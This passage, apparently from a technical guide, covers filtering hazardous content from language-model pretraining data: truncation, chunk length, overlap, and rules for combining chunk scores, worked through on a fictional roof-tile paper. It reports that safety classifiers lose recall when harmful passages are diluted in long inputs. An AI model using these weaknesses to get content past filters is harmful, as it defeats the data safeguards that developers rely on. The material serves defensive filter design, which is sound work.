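The experiment also tested the filter on few tables from papers. Nearly 23% of the data in the final stage of training came from peS2o, whose creators had already removed the tables. About 31 million of the 39 million records in peS2o's current version contain only a title and an abstract. Good results on this data are therefore weak evidence that the filter can handle full papers with their tables and supplements.

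### Ways to restore the context

Developers can give the classifier the missing context in several ways. No published experiment appears to compare these methods in a hazard filter, so the table is based on how each one works.

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rejoin files by identifier | Finding the links and reading much more text | Harmless articles dropped because of an error in one attachment |
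| Add the title and abstract to each fragment | Space in the context window | Harmless fragments of articles on sensitive subjects |
| Write out tables with their headers | More tokens per row | Few, since the headers belong to the table |
| Train the classifier on each format | Labelled examples | Many, if the examples in a format are mostly hazardous |
| Pass on the article's verdict | Almost nothing once the files are linked | Every attachment of a wrongly flagged article |

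Most of these methods can be applied to the classifier's copy of the text without changing the text that the model trains on. The classifier still reads every token in the training text, with some extra text around it, so this doesn't create a blind spot.

Developers can use identifiers to match separated files to their article. Gobeill and colleagues name each supplementary file by combining the article's PubMed Central number with the file name, so anyone can find its article. Other collections require more steps. Each peS2o record has an ID from Semantic Scholar, a search service for scientific papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) describes separate datasets for metadata, abstracts and full text, linked by ID. S2ORC's metadata includes PubMed Central numbers where they exist, and PubMed Central's current *FTP Service* page offers a file that matches its numbers to other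 identifiers, such as DOIs. For a PDF from a web crawl, the developer may have to look for the article's number in the web address or the text, and some PDFs won't have it in either place.

Classifying every supplementary file along with its article takes a lot of compute. In the sample from Wei and colleagues, the supplementary tables averaged about 940,000 bytes per article with supplements. At four bytes per token, that fills about 29 windows of an 8,192-token classifier, compared with two for the average article. A few very large files probably account for much of that average. Rejoining only the PDF and Word files with their articles would avoid most of the added compute.

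A developer who rejoins files for the blocklist or the classifier can still drop them separately. The filter can record which file each flagged passage came from, so a mistaken flag in one spreadsheet need not remove a harmless article.

Title-and-abstract records in peS2o average 194 words, or roughly 260 tokens. Adding one to each classifier window would take up about 3% of an 8,192-token window but half of a 512-token window, which would double the number of classifier runs for a long document. For code, the opening lines of the README can be added instead.

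The added text can also mislead the classifier. If every fragment of the tile paper begins with an abstract about roof weathering, the recipe may look more harmless than it did alone. The abstract doesn't mention Tessaly blue, so it doesn't identify compound 4. A developer could add the sentence that defines compound 4, score each fragment with and without the added text, and keep the higher score. This roughly doubles the compute and produces more false positives.

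A pipeline can write out each table row with its column labels and units before classification, turning "B 55 45 940 120" into "Mix B: blue frit 55 g, clay 45 g, peak 940 °C, hold 120 min", with the caption above. This makes each row two or three times as long, which is acceptable for a table in an article but wasteful for a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. For large files, repeating the caption and header row at the top of each chunk adds much less text.

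This only works if extraction preserved the headers. Kensho's *Introducing PubTables-v2* presents more than 500,000 annotated tables, linked to their captions and footers where they appear on a page. Developers can use these to train software that keeps the parts of a table together.

The rewriting method that O'Brien and colleagues used for lectures and exams should also work for training filters on tables, notes and scripts. Generating synthetic data took about half of their filter's total compute, but only about 0.4% as much compute as training the language model.

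The balance of examples matters as much as their number. In the classifier's training set, 71% of the rewritten documents came from papers with the target knowledge, compared with 34% of the whole set. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to associate exam style with hazardous content. A developer who adds hazardous spreadsheets should therefore add plenty of harmless ones, or the filter may flag ordinary data.

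If the filter flags an article, it can also drop the article's supplements without classifying them. In the sample from Wei and colleagues, articles with supplements had 2.4 supplementary files on average, so wrongly flagging one of them would typically remove two or three more files. That loss may be acceptable when the supplements are in formats that the classifier handles badly.

An article's low hazard score should not carry over to its supplementary files in the same way. The low score is correct for the tile paper's article, but a filter that also applied it to the supplement would let the recipe through without checking it.

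## Deciding how much of a long document the classifier reads

When a document is longer than the classifier's window, the filter needs a rule for which part to read. The table shows five options applied to the full tile paper, in which the 400-token recipe for Tessaly blue starts at token 22,000. The first three options read at most 8,192 tokens in total.

| Option | What the classifier reads | Does it read the recipe? |
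|---|---|---|
| Beginning only | Tokens 1 to 8,192 | No |
| Beginning and end | The first 4,096 and last 4,096 tokens | No, because the second part starts at token 25,905 |
| Sampled windows | Sixteen random stretches of 512 tokens | About a 6% chance of reading all of it |
| Full coverage in chunks | All 30,000 tokens, in four runs | Yes |
| One long-context model | All 30,000 tokens, in one run | Yes, but the recipe is only 1.3% of the input |

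The first three are forms of *truncation*, which means reading only part of a document. Truncation became common because many text classifiers are built on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that reads at most 512 tokens. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) describes cutting long documents to their first 512 tokens as common practice.

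A filter that reads only a fixed part of each document can catch or miss hazardous content by luck. If it read only the last 8,192 tokens of the tile paper, it would catch the recipe with just 191 tokens to spare. Another page of notes at the end would push the recipe out of the window.

### The chance of reading a passage

Suppose a document has L tokens, the classifier reads the first W of them, and the hazardous passage is s tokens long. The passage can start at any of L − s + 1 positions. It lies wholly inside the window only if it starts at one of the first W − s + 1. If every position is equally likely, the chance that the classifier reads the whole passage is:

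(W − s + 1) / (L − s + 1)

The formula applies when the passage fits in the window and the document does not. For the tile paper, it gives 7,793 / 29,601, or about 26%, with an 8,192-token window and 113 / 29,601, or about 0.4%, with a 512-token window. The larger window is 16 times as long but 69 times as likely to contain the whole recipe, because a 400-token passage can start at only 113 positions in a 512-token window and still fit.

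| Document length | 512-token window | 4,096-token window | 8,192-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.2% | 39% | 81% |
| 30,000 tokens | 0.4% | 12% | 26% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.1% | 4% | 8% |

Splitting the same number of tokens between the beginning and the end of the document changes little. Two windows of 4,096 tokens have a combined 25% chance of containing the whole passage, slightly less than one window of 8,192, because two edges can cut the passage instead of one.

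If the classifier reads sixteen random 512-token windows, there is only a 6% chance that one contains the entire recipe, but about a 25% chance that one contains at least half of it and a 40% chance that one contains some of it. A single random window of the same total length, 8,192 tokens, would contain the entire recipe about 35% of the time. How well the short windows work therefore depends on how much of a recipe the classifier needs to read.

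### Hazardous passages probably come late

The formula assumes that a passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in a document, so it overestimates how well a filter that reads only the beginning will perform. Scientific papers open with a title, an abstract and an introduction, which seldom contain instructions. Some journals print the methods after the discussion, and supplements come last.

A filter that reads only the first 8,192 tokens of the tile paper misses every passage in the supplement, which starts after the 9,000-token article. If a 400-token passage is at a random place in the article instead, the filter has a 91% chance (7,793 / 8,601) of reading all of it. If q is the share of hazardous passages that are in supplements, the overall chance of reading a whole passage in papers like this one is 0.91 × (1 − q), which is 45% if half of the passages are in supplements and 9% if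 nine in ten are. There appears to be no published count of q, so a developer would have to label the positions of some real passages to work out what share truncation misses.

Storing the supplement as a separate record helps only a little. The recipe would then start at token 13,000 of a 21,000-token document, which is still well outside the first 8,192 tokens.

### How many documents are long

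Most documents in a web corpus fit in an 8,192-token window. The pretraining data O'Brien and colleagues used averages about 1,220 tokens per document. In the smaller, higher-quality mixture they used for the last stage of training, Wikipedia articles average about 600 tokens, and peS2o records, most of which are only titles and abstracts, average about 370.

The longest documents in a dataset can be far longer than the average, though. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) lists document lengths for eight standard datasets. Articles in Sogou News, a Chinese news collection, average 737 tokens, but the longest has 47,988. Posts in Yahoo! Answers average 131 tokens, and the longest has 4,018.

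A few long documents can hold much of a corpus's text. For example, a corpus of 1,000 documents might have 990 with 600 tokens each and 10 with 62,600 each. The average is 1,220 tokens, the same as in the web data that O'Brien and colleagues used. A filter that reads the first 8,192 tokens of each document would read 99% of the documents in full but only 55% of the tokens, and the language model would train on the other 45% unscreened.

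The real distribution is less extreme than this for web pages but may be close to it for PDFs. In the 2021 collection of PDFs described earlier, the longest 5% of documents held more than half of the text. A developer can measure the gap by dividing the number of tokens the filter reads by the number in the corpus. Measuring each source separately makes sense because millions of short web pages can hide a poor result for books and papers.

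### Studies of truncation

Researchers who classify documents by topic or sentiment have often found that truncation reduces accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDb film reviews and Sogou News, and compared several ways of handling documents longer than 512 tokens. Reading the first 128 and last 382 tokens gave the lowest error rates, 5.42% on IMDb and 2.43% on Sogou, compared with 5.63% and 2.58% for reading only the beginning. They also tried splitting each document into pieces, encoding every piece and combining the results. The best of these methods had error rates of 5.49% and 2.47%, slightly worse than reading just the beginning and end.

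But only 13% of the IMDb reviews had more than 512 tokens, so for most reviews all of these methods read the same text. The beginning-only method misclassified about 50 more reviews than the best method, in a test set of 25,000.

The best part of a document to keep, and how much accuracy is lost by cutting the rest, depend on the kind of document. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) reports that keeping the beginning of news articles worked better than any other truncation, including the mixture of beginning and end that Sun and colleagues preferred. It attributes this to the news articles in its dataset putting their main information first. *DocBERT* (2019) found that shortening the input barely hurt accuracy on Reuters news but sharply reduced it on IMDb, where cutting reviews to 256 tokens made BERT less accurate than an older, much smaller type of model.

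In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) reversed the order of the sections in a collection of EU laws, which moved the two most informative sections from the start to the end. The score of a BERT classifier that read only the first 512 tokens fell from 73.1 to 70.5. They also joined pairs of book summaries, so that a classifier had to identify the subjects of both. The same BERT classifier scored 52.2, while Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens, scored 57.8. Adding 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences to BERT's input raised its score to 56.6 but doubled the computation. Longformer took about 12 times as long as BERT.

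These tests are mild because the documents were not much longer than the window. The EU laws averaged 708 tokens and the paired summaries 1,149. In the tile paper, by contrast, a 512-token window covers less than 2% of the text.

Dai and colleagues used longer documents and found much larger losses. Their main dataset, MIMIC-III, contains hospital discharge summaries averaging about 2,000 words, and the task is to identify which of 50 common diagnoses and procedures apply to each patient. Another dataset, ECtHR, contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the task is to identify which articles of the human rights convention a state allegedly violated. The last column in the table is for a model that encodes short segments of a document separately and then combines them.

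| Dataset | First 512 tokens | Random 512 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (hospital summaries) | 56.1 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| ECtHR (court cases) | 73.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| 20 News (newsgroup posts, by topic) | 86.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 |

The scores are accuracy for 20 News and F1 for the other two. Truncation hardly lowered the accuracy of topic labels for newsgroup posts, partly because most of the posts are short. For hospital summaries, it lowered F1 by more than 13 points. Doubling the input again, to 8,192 tokens, raised F1 only to 70.1, probably because few summaries are that long.

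Of these tasks, coding hospital summaries is most like hazard filtering. A summary may mention a diagnosis in a single sentence, and a classifier that does not read that sentence is unlikely to guess the diagnosis from the rest. The patient's other symptoms and treatments do offer some clues, whereas the rest of a document about roof tiles gives no clue that it includes a recipe for blue pigment.

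Dai and colleagues also tried selecting the 512 most informative tokens, using a standard formula that favours words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. This did slightly worse than reading the beginning on both MIMIC-III and ECtHR. It would also be a poor choice for a hazard filter, because in the tile paper it would mostly select words about roofs.

### Why good topic results do not carry over to hazard

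A filter that misses a hazardous passage can still flag the document because of the text around it. Let c be the chance that the classifier reads the passage. Let r be the share of hazardous documents it flags when it does read the passage, and f the share it flags when it reads only other parts of the document. Ignoring passages that it reads in part, recall is:

c × r + (1 − c) × f

Suppose c = 26%, as for the tile paper, and the classifier is good, with r = 95%. If the hazardous documents are virology papers and the filter targets virology, the opening pages are nearly as revealing as the rest, so f might be 90%. Recall is then 91%. If the hazardous documents are like the tile paper, f is about the same as the false positive rate, say 1%, and recall is 25%.

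The same classifier and truncation produce both results, so testing only on virology papers would not reveal the problem. Even if r were 100%, recall on documents like the tile paper would be under 27%.

Truncation can also damage the classifier's training. If experts label whole papers and the developer trains the classifier on the first 8,192 tokens of each, the tile paper becomes a training example that is labeled hazardous but contains only a discussion of weathered roofs. With enough examples like this, the classifier may learn to flag harmless openings. Labeling individual passages avoids this problem but takes experts longer.

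### Whether a long window solves the problem

Some current models can read the whole tile paper at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, list filtering pretraining data as one use for such models. They argue that scoring a long text one sentence at a time costs too much and ignores each sentence's context. Context matters when the tile paper's supplement calls the pigment only "compound 4", because a model that reads the supplement together with the article can connect that name with Tessaly blue.

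Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested whether models can find short harmful passages in long inputs. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, without further training. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and asked the models to give the numbers of the harmful ones. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences.

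Llama 3 found fewer harmful sentences when their number stayed fixed and harmless ones were added, and the other two models behaved similarly. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 found harmful sentences best in the first third and worst in the last third. In longer lists, harmful sentences in the middle were sometimes as easy to find as those at the beginning.

This task is harder than hazard filtering in one respect. Models had to identify which sentences were harmful, and they were worse at that than at estimating how many there were, whereas a filter only has to notice that a document contains something hazardous. But the task is also easier because harmful sentences made up at least 5% of the text in most of the tests, while the recipe makes up 1.3% of the tile paper.

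*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guardrails, which are safety classifiers that check the messages people send to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. It took labelled examples from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text to reach lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. It placed the examples at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points between, which produced 30,400 test inputs. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that five of the classifiers caught.

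| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Across the 15 classifiers and settings the team tested, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Part of WildGuard's sharp drop came from invalid formatting. About 40% of its outputs at the longest length were not valid answers, and the team counted those as wrong.

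The share of harmless inputs that the classifiers correctly passed changed by only 1.3 points on average, so a developer who monitored only false positives would see almost no sign that recall had fallen.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether length itself caused the drop in recall. They made a second set of long inputs by repeating the harmful example instead of adding harmless filler. Recall on these fell from 85% to 68%, while recall on the inputs with filler fell from 76% to 25%. So most of the loss came from *dilution*, the shrinking share of the input that is harmful. Some of the remaining loss may come from inputs that exceeded a model's window.

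Part of the explanation is *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each token of its input. In six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the input grew, and shifted to the filler. The models' outputs then favoured "unsafe" less strongly.

When Chen and colleagues gave the six classifiers only the harmful passage, average recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they gave them an equal amount of random filler instead, recall dropped to 24%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the shortened version still contains the passage. Splitting the input into chunks meets that condition, because every part of the text is in some chunk. In their tests, chunking raised the six classifiers' average score by 22% across five benchmarks, with chunk settings that depended on the length of the input.

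These results may overstate the problem for a hazard filter. The guardrails were trained almost entirely on short text, and a classifier trained on long papers with short hazardous passages might do better. The gpt-oss-safeguard result shows that a large drop is not inevitable, but that model has 20 billion parameters and reasons before it answers, so running it over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of compute. The results also suggest that an 8,192-token window is not always safe, since LlamaGuard3 had already lost 40 points at 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens.

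Reading everything at once also takes more computation. A standard model compares every token with every other token, so doubling the input quadruples the comparisons. Reading the tile paper takes about 900 million comparisons in one run and about 230 million in four chunks. Longformer and similar models need fewer because they compare each token mainly with nearby tokens.

### What full coverage costs

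O'Brien and colleagues had their classifier read the whole of each document flagged by their blocklist, in chunks. The classifier was a fine-tuned ModernBERT, which did better than BERT and a version of BERT trained on scientific text. They attribute this to ModernBERT's longer window of 8,192 tokens, but it is also a newer model, so the window may not be the only reason. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about another safety classifier, likewise describes running a small detector of malicious prompts, with a 512-token window, over overlapping chunks.

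Classifying the pretraining data took about 0.2% as much computation as training the language model, according to figures from O'Brien and colleagues. The blocklist kept about 92% of the documents from going to the classifier. Without it, classification would have taken about 2.6% as much computation as training if the documents sent to the classifier were of average length. The figure would be lower if they were longer, which they probably were, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms.

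Reading documents in full is worth the extra computation when the filter uses only a fraction of a percent of the compute that training does. In the hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, reading every token takes about 1.8 times as much computation as reading the first 8,192 tokens of each document, and it covers the 45% of the text that truncation would skip.

A developer who still cannot run the classifier on every full document can have the blocklist search record where each match occurred and centre the classifier's windows on the matches, which is better than reading only the beginning. In the tile paper, a match for "Tessaly blue" in the recipe would direct the classifier to the right part of the supplement. The method fails if the recipe uses only the name "compound 4", because the matches would then be elsewhere in the paper. Adding a few random windows would give the filter some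 chance of finding such a passage, but the chance is small for a 400-token recipe in a long document.

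## Cutting a document into chunks

A filter that reads every document in full still needs rules for chunk length, where to cut and how much neighbouring chunks overlap. With 8,192-token chunks, the recipe for Tessaly blue happens to fall inside the third chunk. With 512-token chunks, the 43rd chunk ends at token 22,016, so it holds only the first 17 tokens of the recipe, and the 44th holds the other 383. If those 17 tokens are a heading that names the pigment, the 44th chunk contains the firing instructions without the name, and the name is at the end of the 43rd, which is otherwise about something else.

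### Short chunks lose context and long chunks dilute

A 400-token recipe in an otherwise harmless document fills 78% of a 512-token chunk if it falls wholly inside one, but only 5% of an 8,192-token chunk. In Chen, Wu and Hu's guardrail tests, recall fell as the harmless text around an example grew, which suggests that many classifiers would miss the recipe more often in the longer chunk.

The shorter chunk has little room for anything that explains the recipe. If the list of raw materials comes a page earlier, the classifier scores the firing instructions without it. Even 8,192 tokens can be too few. The tile paper defines "compound 4" in its article, which ends at token 9,000, so the third chunk, which starts at token 16,385, doesn't include the definition. Adding the definition to each chunk, as described earlier, helps at either size.

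Dai and colleagues, who used a second small model to combine separately encoded segments, found no single best length. Performance on hospital summaries began to fall once segments were longer than 128 tokens, but longer segments did better on human rights cases, plausibly because a legal complaint takes pages to set out and a diagnosis does not. Still, 128 tokens would be a poor choice for most hazard filters. The second model gave each segment some of the context it lacked, and a filter that scores chunks independently has no way to do this.

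### How often a boundary cuts a passage

Suppose chunks are W tokens long and do not overlap, and a passage of s tokens starts at a random place in a long document. Its first token is equally likely to be at any of the W positions in a chunk. The passage fits if it starts at one of the first W − s + 1 positions, and it runs past the end if it starts at one of the other s − 1. The chance of a cut is therefore:

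(s − 1) / W

If chunks don't overlap, a 400-token passage has a 78% chance of being cut with 512-token chunks and a 5% chance with 8,192-token chunks. The passage's share of a chunk is almost the same, because both are about the passage length divided by the chunk length. A developer can therefore make cuts rarer only by using longer chunks, which dilute the passage in the same proportion.

When a chunk boundary splits the 400-token recipe in two, one chunk still contains at least 200 of the recipe's tokens, or 39% of a 512-token chunk. The effect on detection depends on which parts of the recipe fall on each side. Losing 17 tokens that include the pigment's name may matter more than losing 100 tokens about stirring.

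### Overlap and stride

Overlapping chunks prevent a passage from being cut, without adding harmless text around it. Each chunk of W tokens repeats the last O tokens of the one before, so the *stride*, the distance from the start of one chunk to the start of the next, is W − O.

An overlap of at least s − 1 tokens guarantees that some chunk contains the whole passage. In the worst case, only the passage's last token falls past the end of a chunk, so the next chunk must repeat the other s − 1 tokens to contain the whole passage. The longest safe stride is therefore W − s + 1. At that stride, the filter processes about W / (W − s + 1) times as many tokens on a long document as it would without overlap. The table gives the results for a 400-token passage.

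| Chunk length | Passage's share of the chunk, and chance of a cut without overlap | Longest safe stride | Compute compared with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 78% | 113 | 4.5 times |
| 1,024 | 39% | 625 | 1.6 times |
| 2,048 | About 20% | 1,649 | 1.24 times |
| 4,096 | 10% | 3,697 | 1.11 times |
| 8,192 | 5% | 7,793 | 1.05 times |

With 512-token chunks, full protection increases the number of chunks in the tile paper from 59 to 262, and each extra chunk is another chance of a false positive. Short documents need fewer extra chunks. A web page of 1,220 tokens, the average in the data O'Brien's team used, would go from three chunks to eight, and a page that fits in one chunk would need no extra chunks.

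Fixed-size overlapping segments date back to at least 2019, when *Hierarchical Transformers for Long Document Classification* used them to process long texts with BERT. Published schemes often make the overlap a round fraction of the chunk. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), for example, cut reactor handbooks into 1,000-character chunks for a language model to consult, and each chunk shared 200 characters with the next. Only 200 of every 800 characters appear twice, so the overlap does not place every assertion in more than one chunk, as the paper claims. It does guarantee that any assertion of up to 201 characters, or two or three lines of text, appears whole in at least one chunk.

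A round fraction can be far too little or more than enough. If the overlap is shorter than s − 1, the chance of a cut is:

(s − 1 − O) / (W − O)

Overlapping 512-token chunks by 20% lowers the chance of cutting the recipe only from 78% to 72%. In 8,192-token chunks, a 20% overlap is about four times what is needed to keep the recipe whole. Dai and colleagues got better results when each segment repeated the last quarter of the previous one, but their second model could also combine information from passages that were still split between segments.

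A developer without enough compute for full protection can get most of it with a smaller overlap. When a boundary cuts a passage of s tokens, both chunks contain the O shared tokens, so their portions of the passage add up to s + O tokens and the larger has at least half of that. An overlap of 200 tokens therefore puts at least 300 of the recipe's 400 tokens in one 512-token chunk. This takes 1.6 times the compute of no overlap, while full protection takes 4.5 times.

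O'Brien and colleagues don't report their classifier's chunk length or overlap. If they used the full 8,192-token window without overlap, chunk boundaries would have split about one in twenty 400-token passages in long documents, and dilution would have affected every such passage.

### Fixed lengths, paragraphs, sections and pages

A filter can also cut where the document itself has breaks. How well that works depends on how the authors laid out the procedure.

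| Chunk | Where the cuts fall | What happens to steps spread across a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Anywhere, even inside a word | Steps stay together if they are close enough and no boundary falls between them |
| Paragraph | At paragraph breaks, if extraction kept them | Each step may become its own chunk |
| Section | At headings | Steps stay together only if they share a heading |
| Page | At page breaks, which ignore meaning | Steps on different pages are separated |

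Paragraph chunks work badly for recipes. If the recipe for Tessaly blue is a numbered list, the filter may score "Fire at 940 °C for two hours" by itself, and that line could come from any pottery manual. Section chunks would keep the list together, but a methods section can be longer than the classifier's window, so the filter needs to cut long sections at a fixed length. Page chunks make it easy for a reviewer to find a flagged passage in a PDF, but most web pages have no page breaks.

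Dai and colleagues compared splitting documents at paragraph breaks with splitting them into equal-length chunks. Splitting at paragraph breaks did not improve results on the court cases and made them substantially worse on the hospital summaries. The comparison put paragraph splitting at some disadvantage, because the model required segments of equal length. Long paragraphs were cut off and short ones were padded, so the model read less text within the same limit.

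A compromise is to cut at a fixed length but extend each chunk to the end of its last sentence. Rudra, Fernando and Anand (2021), in *An In-depth Analysis of Passage-Level Label Transfer for Contextual Document Ranking*, did this with 100-word passages. It prevents broken sentences with almost no extra work, but a boundary can still fall between two steps of a procedure.

None of these rules helps when the steps are far apart. Suppose the proportions for Tessaly blue are at token 10,000, the grinding instructions at token 19,000 and the firing temperature at token 28,000. An 8,192-token chunk can't contain more than one of these, however much the chunks overlap. The filter would need a longer window, or a way to combine weak evidence from several chunks.

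### Labels that belong to the whole document

The easiest way to get training data for a chunk classifier is to give each chunk its paper's label. This labels every chunk of a harmless paper correctly, but if an expert marks the tile paper as hazardous, 57 of its 59 chunks of 512 tokens get the wrong label because they contain none of the recipe. These mislabeled chunks mislead the classifier in the same way as truncated training papers do.

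Rudra and colleagues measured the effect in document search, where the label records whether a document is relevant to a query. They trained one BERT model on passages that inherited their document's label and another on passages that a separate model had picked out as relevant. With 2,000 training queries on a collection of long web documents, the first model scored 0.535 for the quality of its top 20 results, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second scored 0.592. Training on all 367,000 queries lowered the first model's score to 0.310 because the errors in the inherited labels were systematic. The second model did not get worse as its training set grew.

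Longer, overlapping passages reduced the damage. With 150-word passages that overlapped by 75 words, the model with inherited labels scored 0.452 instead of 0.310. The improvement cannot be attributed to overlap alone, because the passages were also longer and the scheme used at most 30 per document.

Labels transfer more safely from a passage to its document than from a document to its chunks. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021), which describes the data for a search competition, marked a document as relevant if it contained a relevant passage, and models trained on those labels benefited from them. A hazard filter can use the same logic if experts mark the hazardous passages within documents. The developer then has to decide how to label a chunk that contains only 17 tokens of the recipe. One reasonable rule is to label a chunk hazardous if it contains at least half of the passage, and to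 leave chunks with a smaller part of it out of the training set.

Rathi and Radford got better results with inherited labels. They trained classifiers that judge single tokens, giving each token the label of its whole document or sentence. These classifiers, and the filters built from them, did only slightly worse than those based on token labels, though the gap grew with the size of the language model. Most of the text in a document about medicine, their proxy domain, is probably medical, so the inherited labels were mostly right. In a separate test, they trained a larger document classifier on labels from a weaker one, and it did worse than the weaker one. Neither result shows how well a chunk classifier would work on papers like the tile paper.

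A second mismatch arises when a classifier is trained on whole papers and then scores fragments. Papers start with a title and an abstract, while the third chunk of a long paper may start mid-sentence in a list of kiln settings. O'Brien and colleagues had labels for whole papers but scored chunks, so their filter may have had this problem on documents longer than the classifier's window.

Cutting the training papers by the same rule as the corpus and then relabelling the chunks fixes both mismatches. Only chunks from papers marked hazardous need relabelling, and O'Brien's training set had 15,231 such papers, not counting rewritten copies. Labelling the 75,000 web documents in that set with a large language model took roughly 0.14% as much computation as training the final model. Relabelling the chunks would probably take a similar amount.

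### The language model has its own boundaries

The training pipeline cuts documents separately from the filter. Glarou and Jaggi used 2,048-token training sequences, as did O'Brien and colleagues. One such sequence holds the tile paper's whole recipe, which 512-token filter chunks split. If the filter and the training pipeline both count from the first token, there is a 58% chance that the filter splits a 400-token passage but the model gets it whole. Sequence boundaries are harder to predict when the pipeline joins documents end to end before cutting them.

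*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models learn from their training data, notes that cutting text at a fixed length can split the names of people and things. Its training code ends a sequence just before a name that would be split and pads the rest. A hazard filter could similarly move any chunk boundary that falls close to a blocklist match. This matters more for the filter than for the language model, because a model that trains on both halves of a recipe loses some context but none of the text.

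### Choosing a chunk length and stride

A developer can work out both numbers from the shortest passage the filter has to catch and the compute available.

1. **Assume a shortest passage of s tokens.** An overlap of s − 1 covers longer passages too, since at least s tokens of any longer passage will lie in one chunk.
2. **Find the shortest affordable chunk.** If the budget allows k times the compute of non-overlapping chunks, the chunk length must be at least k(s − 1) / (k − 1). For a 400-token passage, that is 1,995 tokens if the budget allows 25% more compute, and 798 tokens if it allows twice as much.
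3. **Find the longest chunk that works.** Insert harmless stand-ins of s tokens into ordinary documents, score them at several chunk lengths, and note where recall starts to fall.
4. **Choose a length between the two limits and set the stride to W − s + 1.** With 2,000-token chunks and a 400-token passage, the stride is 1,601.

Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle to overlapping chunks if a blocklist runs first. For O'Brien's pretraining data, fully overlapping 512-token chunks would raise classification's share of training compute from about 0.2% to about 1%. Without the blocklist, the same overlap could raise it to about 12%.

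Chunks short enough for the classifier to catch a recipe may take too much compute to score with overlap. In that case, the filter can score each document twice, once in 8,192-token chunks with a 399-token overlap and once in 512-token chunks without overlap. This takes less than half the compute of scoring 512-token chunks with a 399-token overlap. One of the long chunks contains the whole recipe and its surrounding text, and one of the short chunks contains at least half the recipe with much less harmless text around it.

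## Combining chunk scores into a keep-or-drop decision

Cutting the tile paper into 512-token chunks produces 59 scores, which the filter must combine into one keep-or-drop decision. Suppose the classifier works well and gives 0.90 to the 44th chunk, which contains nearly all of the recipe for Tessaly blue, and 0.02 to each of the other 58. The paper's overall score can then range from 0.035 to 0.97, depending on the aggregation rule.

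A good rule also has to keep harmless documents, so the table includes each rule's result for a second study of roof tiles. This study is just as long, contains no recipe and scores 0.02 in every chunk. In the formulas, n is the number of chunks, p₁ to pₙ are their scores, and Σ is the sum over all chunks.

| Rule | Formula | Tile paper | Harmless paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-chunk (maximum) | highest pᵢ | 0.90 | 0.02 |
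| Mean | Σpᵢ / n | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Length-weighted mean | Σlᵢpᵢ / Σlᵢ, where lᵢ is the chunk's length in tokens | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top k, with k = 3 | sum of the k highest scores / k | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Count above a threshold t, with t = 0.5 | number of chunks with pᵢ > t | 1 | 0 |
| Share above the same threshold | that number / n | 1.7% | 0% |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 0.97 | 0.70 |
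| Softmax-weighted, linear | Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Softmax-weighted, exponential | Σpᵢexp(pᵢ) / Σexp(pᵢ) | 0.055 | 0.02 |

With a document threshold of 0.5, the any-chunk rule drops the tile paper and keeps the harmless one. Noisy-OR drops both, and the two means, the top-3 mean and the softmax rules keep both. Every rule gives the tile paper the higher score, so each has some threshold that would drop it and keep the harmless one. In practice, whether that threshold is usable depends on what else it would drop.

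### What each rule assumes

The any-chunk rule is right if one hazardous chunk makes a document hazardous, whatever else the document contains. The tile paper would score 0.90 whether it had 59 chunks or 590. O'Brien and colleagues used this rule, and so do researchers who study document search. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) lists it with two alternatives: adding up the scores of all passages, and using only the score of the first passage, which is a form of truncation.

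The any-chunk rule is weak because it depends on a single score. If the classifier wrongly gives 0.90 to one chunk of the harmless paper, the filter drops all 30,000 tokens, even though the other 58 scores are correct.

Taking the mean makes sense if every chunk is equally informative about the document. *On Preserving the Knowledge of Long Clinical Texts* (2023), which averages predictions over chunks of hospital notes, states this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for topic or quality, but in the tile paper the 58 harmless chunks lower the mean to 0.035. A threshold low enough to catch the paper would also drop a harmless pottery guide that scores 0.05 throughout.

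*PARADE* (Li, Yates and colleagues, 2020) describes a principle from search research that adding irrelevant text to a document should lower its score. This suits a search engine, whose users don't want to hunt for the answer, but not a hazard filter, because a language model trains on every token of a hazardous recipe no matter how much unrelated text surrounds it.

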